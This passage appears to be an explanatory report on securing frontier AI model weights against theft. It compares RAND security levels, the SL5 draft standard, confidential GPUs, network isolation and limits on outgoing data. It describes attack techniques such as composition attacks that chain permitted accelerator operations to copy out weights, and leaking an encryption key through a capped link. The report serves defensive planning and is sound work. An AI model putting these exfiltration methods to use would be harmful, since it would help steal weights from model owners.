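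*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores related hardware for AI accelerators, namely a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure. It considers changes ranging from new software to custom chips, and weighs security against speed of deployment. RAND's device would be among the slower options to deploy, because its restrictions have to be in the hardware.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of an accelerator

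The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI companies' security staff, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants US developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

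The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its main use case is a developer whose models carry out AI research internally, so the network can be cut off from the internet. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" contain the machines that hold the most sensitive models. Every program must be tested and signed before it runs in an enclave, so programmers can't experiment with code there.

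The table compares the main accelerator requirements with what NVIDIA documents for Blackwell.

| Requirement | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Root of trust and identity key in the chip | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, on the B200 and B300 |
| Memory isolation that the host cannot override | Partly; the GPU has a firewall but takes commands from a driver in the processor's TEE |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | No promise against sophisticated physical attacks |
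| A signature check on all code, including each operation in a workload | The GPU checks its firmware; the rest depends on the driver |

Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's TEE. The criticism is slightly too broad, since the firewall is inside the GPU. But the practical objection is sound, because an attacker who breaks TDX or SEV-SNP could use the driver to copy the weights out of the GPU.

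Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator. The accelerator would then block the host's access to accelerator memory, decrypt the data, compute, and encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Accelerators would also check one another's identity without relying on the host.

### When permitted operations add up to a theft

Signing every operation isn't enough if an attacker can choose the order. Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed operations that inference needs, one that copies a block of memory and one that encrypts the output area and sends it to the customer. A malicious host working with a customer could copy 1 MB of weights into the output area, send it, and repeat. After 80,000 rounds, they would have all the weights from one of the example model's GPUs.

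Multiplication can leak weights too. If a layer's weight matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), multiplying the input (1, 0) by this matrix gives (2, 1), which is the first row. An interface that returns the results of single layers would reveal the model row by row. Running all the layers before returning anything makes the weights much harder to recover.

Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks, say that current products lack a defence against them, and suggest two. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, so it would reject an unexpected copy into the output area. Or developers could merge many operations into one "fused" kernel and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or combined with other kernels. Developers can do this without the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write.

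*Ascend-CC* (2024) demonstrates the sequence-based approach, using Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. It leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base, so the accelerator controls its own memory and protects the model even from a malicious host. The system ran generative AI models, and its designers considered it practical.

This is good evidence that a different architecture can work, but it comes from a research prototype on one type of chip. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether checking sequences is feasible for training or for research into a model's internal workings. They are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available by their target of 2028 or 2029. They urge developers to approach chipmakers now, because new hardware features take years to design.

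### How long a capped link delays a thief

A limit on outgoing data works differently. It accepts that a thief may reach the weights, and makes removing them too slow to be useful. RAND suggests a server on which researchers can run any code but which returns at most 400 KB per hour. For the example model, that gives

640,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 1,600,000 hours,

or about 183 years.

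A thief may not need every byte of the weights. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with their weights rounded to 4 bits, and that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous on its own. It recommends setting limits as if the model were a tenth of its size or smaller. The table assumes one byte per weight before rounding. Kimi K3's weights already use 4 bits each, so this rounding would not make them smaller.

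| RAND's suggested limit | Whole model, 640 GB | Rounded to 4 bits, 320 GB | A tenth, 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB per hour (SL3 example) | 183 years | 91 years | 18 years |
| 1% of the model's size per year (SL3 example) | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the model's size per year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB per month (SL5, isolated network) | 13 months | 6 months | Under 6 weeks |

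The SL5 limit looks the weakest, but several people must review and approve everything that leaves the isolated network, and SL4's hardware limit still applies to network connections.

One of RAND's other examples is harder to defend because it conflicts with RAND's own recommendation to keep total output under 1% of the model. RAND suggests giving each researcher 1 GB of output per month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled every account could remove 50 GB per month, or 94% of the example model in a year. The owner would need a much lower limit on the combined total.

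The stricter limits are hard to meet while running a public service. At 5% per year, the example model could send out 32 GB annually, or about 1 KB per second. That allows around 250 tokens per second if each token takes up about four bytes of text. In Yin and Wang's tests, a single confidential B300 running a smaller model generated about 4,100 tokens per second, which would be roughly 500 GB of text in a year.

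This helps explain why some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A research model that returns short results can operate under a tight limit, but a popular chatbot can't.

Thiergart and colleagues make hardware limits on outgoing data the last line of defence for their Weight Enclaves. To reduce this data, they suggest removing a model's written reasoning before sending its answer, or sending only a plan that weaker models outside can carry out. They have not specified the limit, and they concede that owners need other controls if the necessary output is not much smaller than the model. Training across several sites could become impractical, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks.

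A data limit also doesn't stop a key from leaking. At 1 KB per second, the example model's 32-byte data key could leave in a thirtieth of a second and unlock any encrypted copy outside the protected site. The owner therefore also has to keep encrypted copies inside the site, or encrypt outside copies under different keys.

### Which protection should come first

The argument for starting with confidential computing is that model owners can use it on rented machines and internet-connected services. Irregular emphasises that RAND strongly recommends using it, when available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked with Anthropic to develop that recommendation into a fuller design. NVIDIA's reference architecture relies on confidential computing even on a customer's premises, where physical attacks are hardest to prevent.

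The case for isolation is that a disconnected network or a slow cable still protects the weights after someone finds a flaw in a chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities divided into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which carry data in only one direction, control the traffic, and designers use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says owners can build such facilities today with proven technology.

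This seems to contradict RAND's own statement in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo likewise wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. But the facilities in the 2026 design don't allow full use. They have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They wouldn't suit a company that changes its inference software every week.

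Network isolation can also protect assets other than the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues include research software among those their isolated network should protect. A confidential GPU does little to protect research ideas that engineers share by email.

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different model owners in mind. A developer that runs research models in its own building should start with isolation and a limit on outgoing data, because neither depends on closed firmware. A public chatbot needs an internet connection and produces too much text for a strict limit, so confidential computing is the more practical first step. When a model runs on a customer's premises, its owner controls neither physical access nor the network connection. Confidential computing may be the only one of these protections available there, although it is also weakest in that setting.

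The two sides disagree about where to spend money and time first, but neither rejects the other's measures. RAND's SL4 requires both confidential computing and a hardware limit, and the SL5 draft requires protected accelerators inside isolated rooms. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and suggests beginning with small government pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

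### Standards still in preparation

Most developers need a target well below SL5 first. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an SL3 standard, but not the standard's requirements. SL3 covers insiders and criminal groups, which a company is more likely to face than a state's top-priority operation. Other speakers presented the SL5 draft and a security framework for AI data centres from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

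NIST also released its own draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. It draws on experience with supercomputers, whose design has strongly influenced these data centres. The draft could help an operator find weaknesses around the GPUs, but it does not certify any product.

Certification would also raise the question of who does the checking. The SL5 draft takes its building rules from those for rooms where the US government handles secret intelligence, but it lets a company's own security chief approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such private approval would give meaningful assurance.

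### What companies say they have adopted

Outsiders can verify little about frontier developers' security. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Thiergart stressed that no company had stated this publicly. The estimate is from May 2025, so some developers have probably progressed.

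A company's actual security can be stronger than its written commitments, which it may also revise, but outsiders can't count on protection it hasn't promised. Nevo criticised version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework for promising only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. According to Nevo, OpenAI's policy contained no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

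Adoption figures for confidential computing are easier to find but are weak evidence of how frontier models are protected. VentureBeat reports a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations used the technology in production and 57% were piloting it. A bank protecting customer records would count the same as an AI developer protecting weights. The consortium also exists to promote the technology.

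### The limits of expert judgement

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's scores are a rough centre of these opinions, so they can't be used to tell who was right. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public, which makes better evidence hard to get.

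Many of the experts also work for companies with a stake in the outcome. The SL5 draft thanks staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chief executive of Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. The draft says they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their knowledge is valuable, but they may be more willing to recommend measures that their employers can provide or afford.

A realistic attempt to steal a model would be more informative than another round of interviews. RAND wants owners to test SL4 systems with automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials to attack important AI systems. These attacks would test the guards, the staff and the confidential GPUs together, although a failed attack would not prove a system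 safe and the results would probably stay secret.
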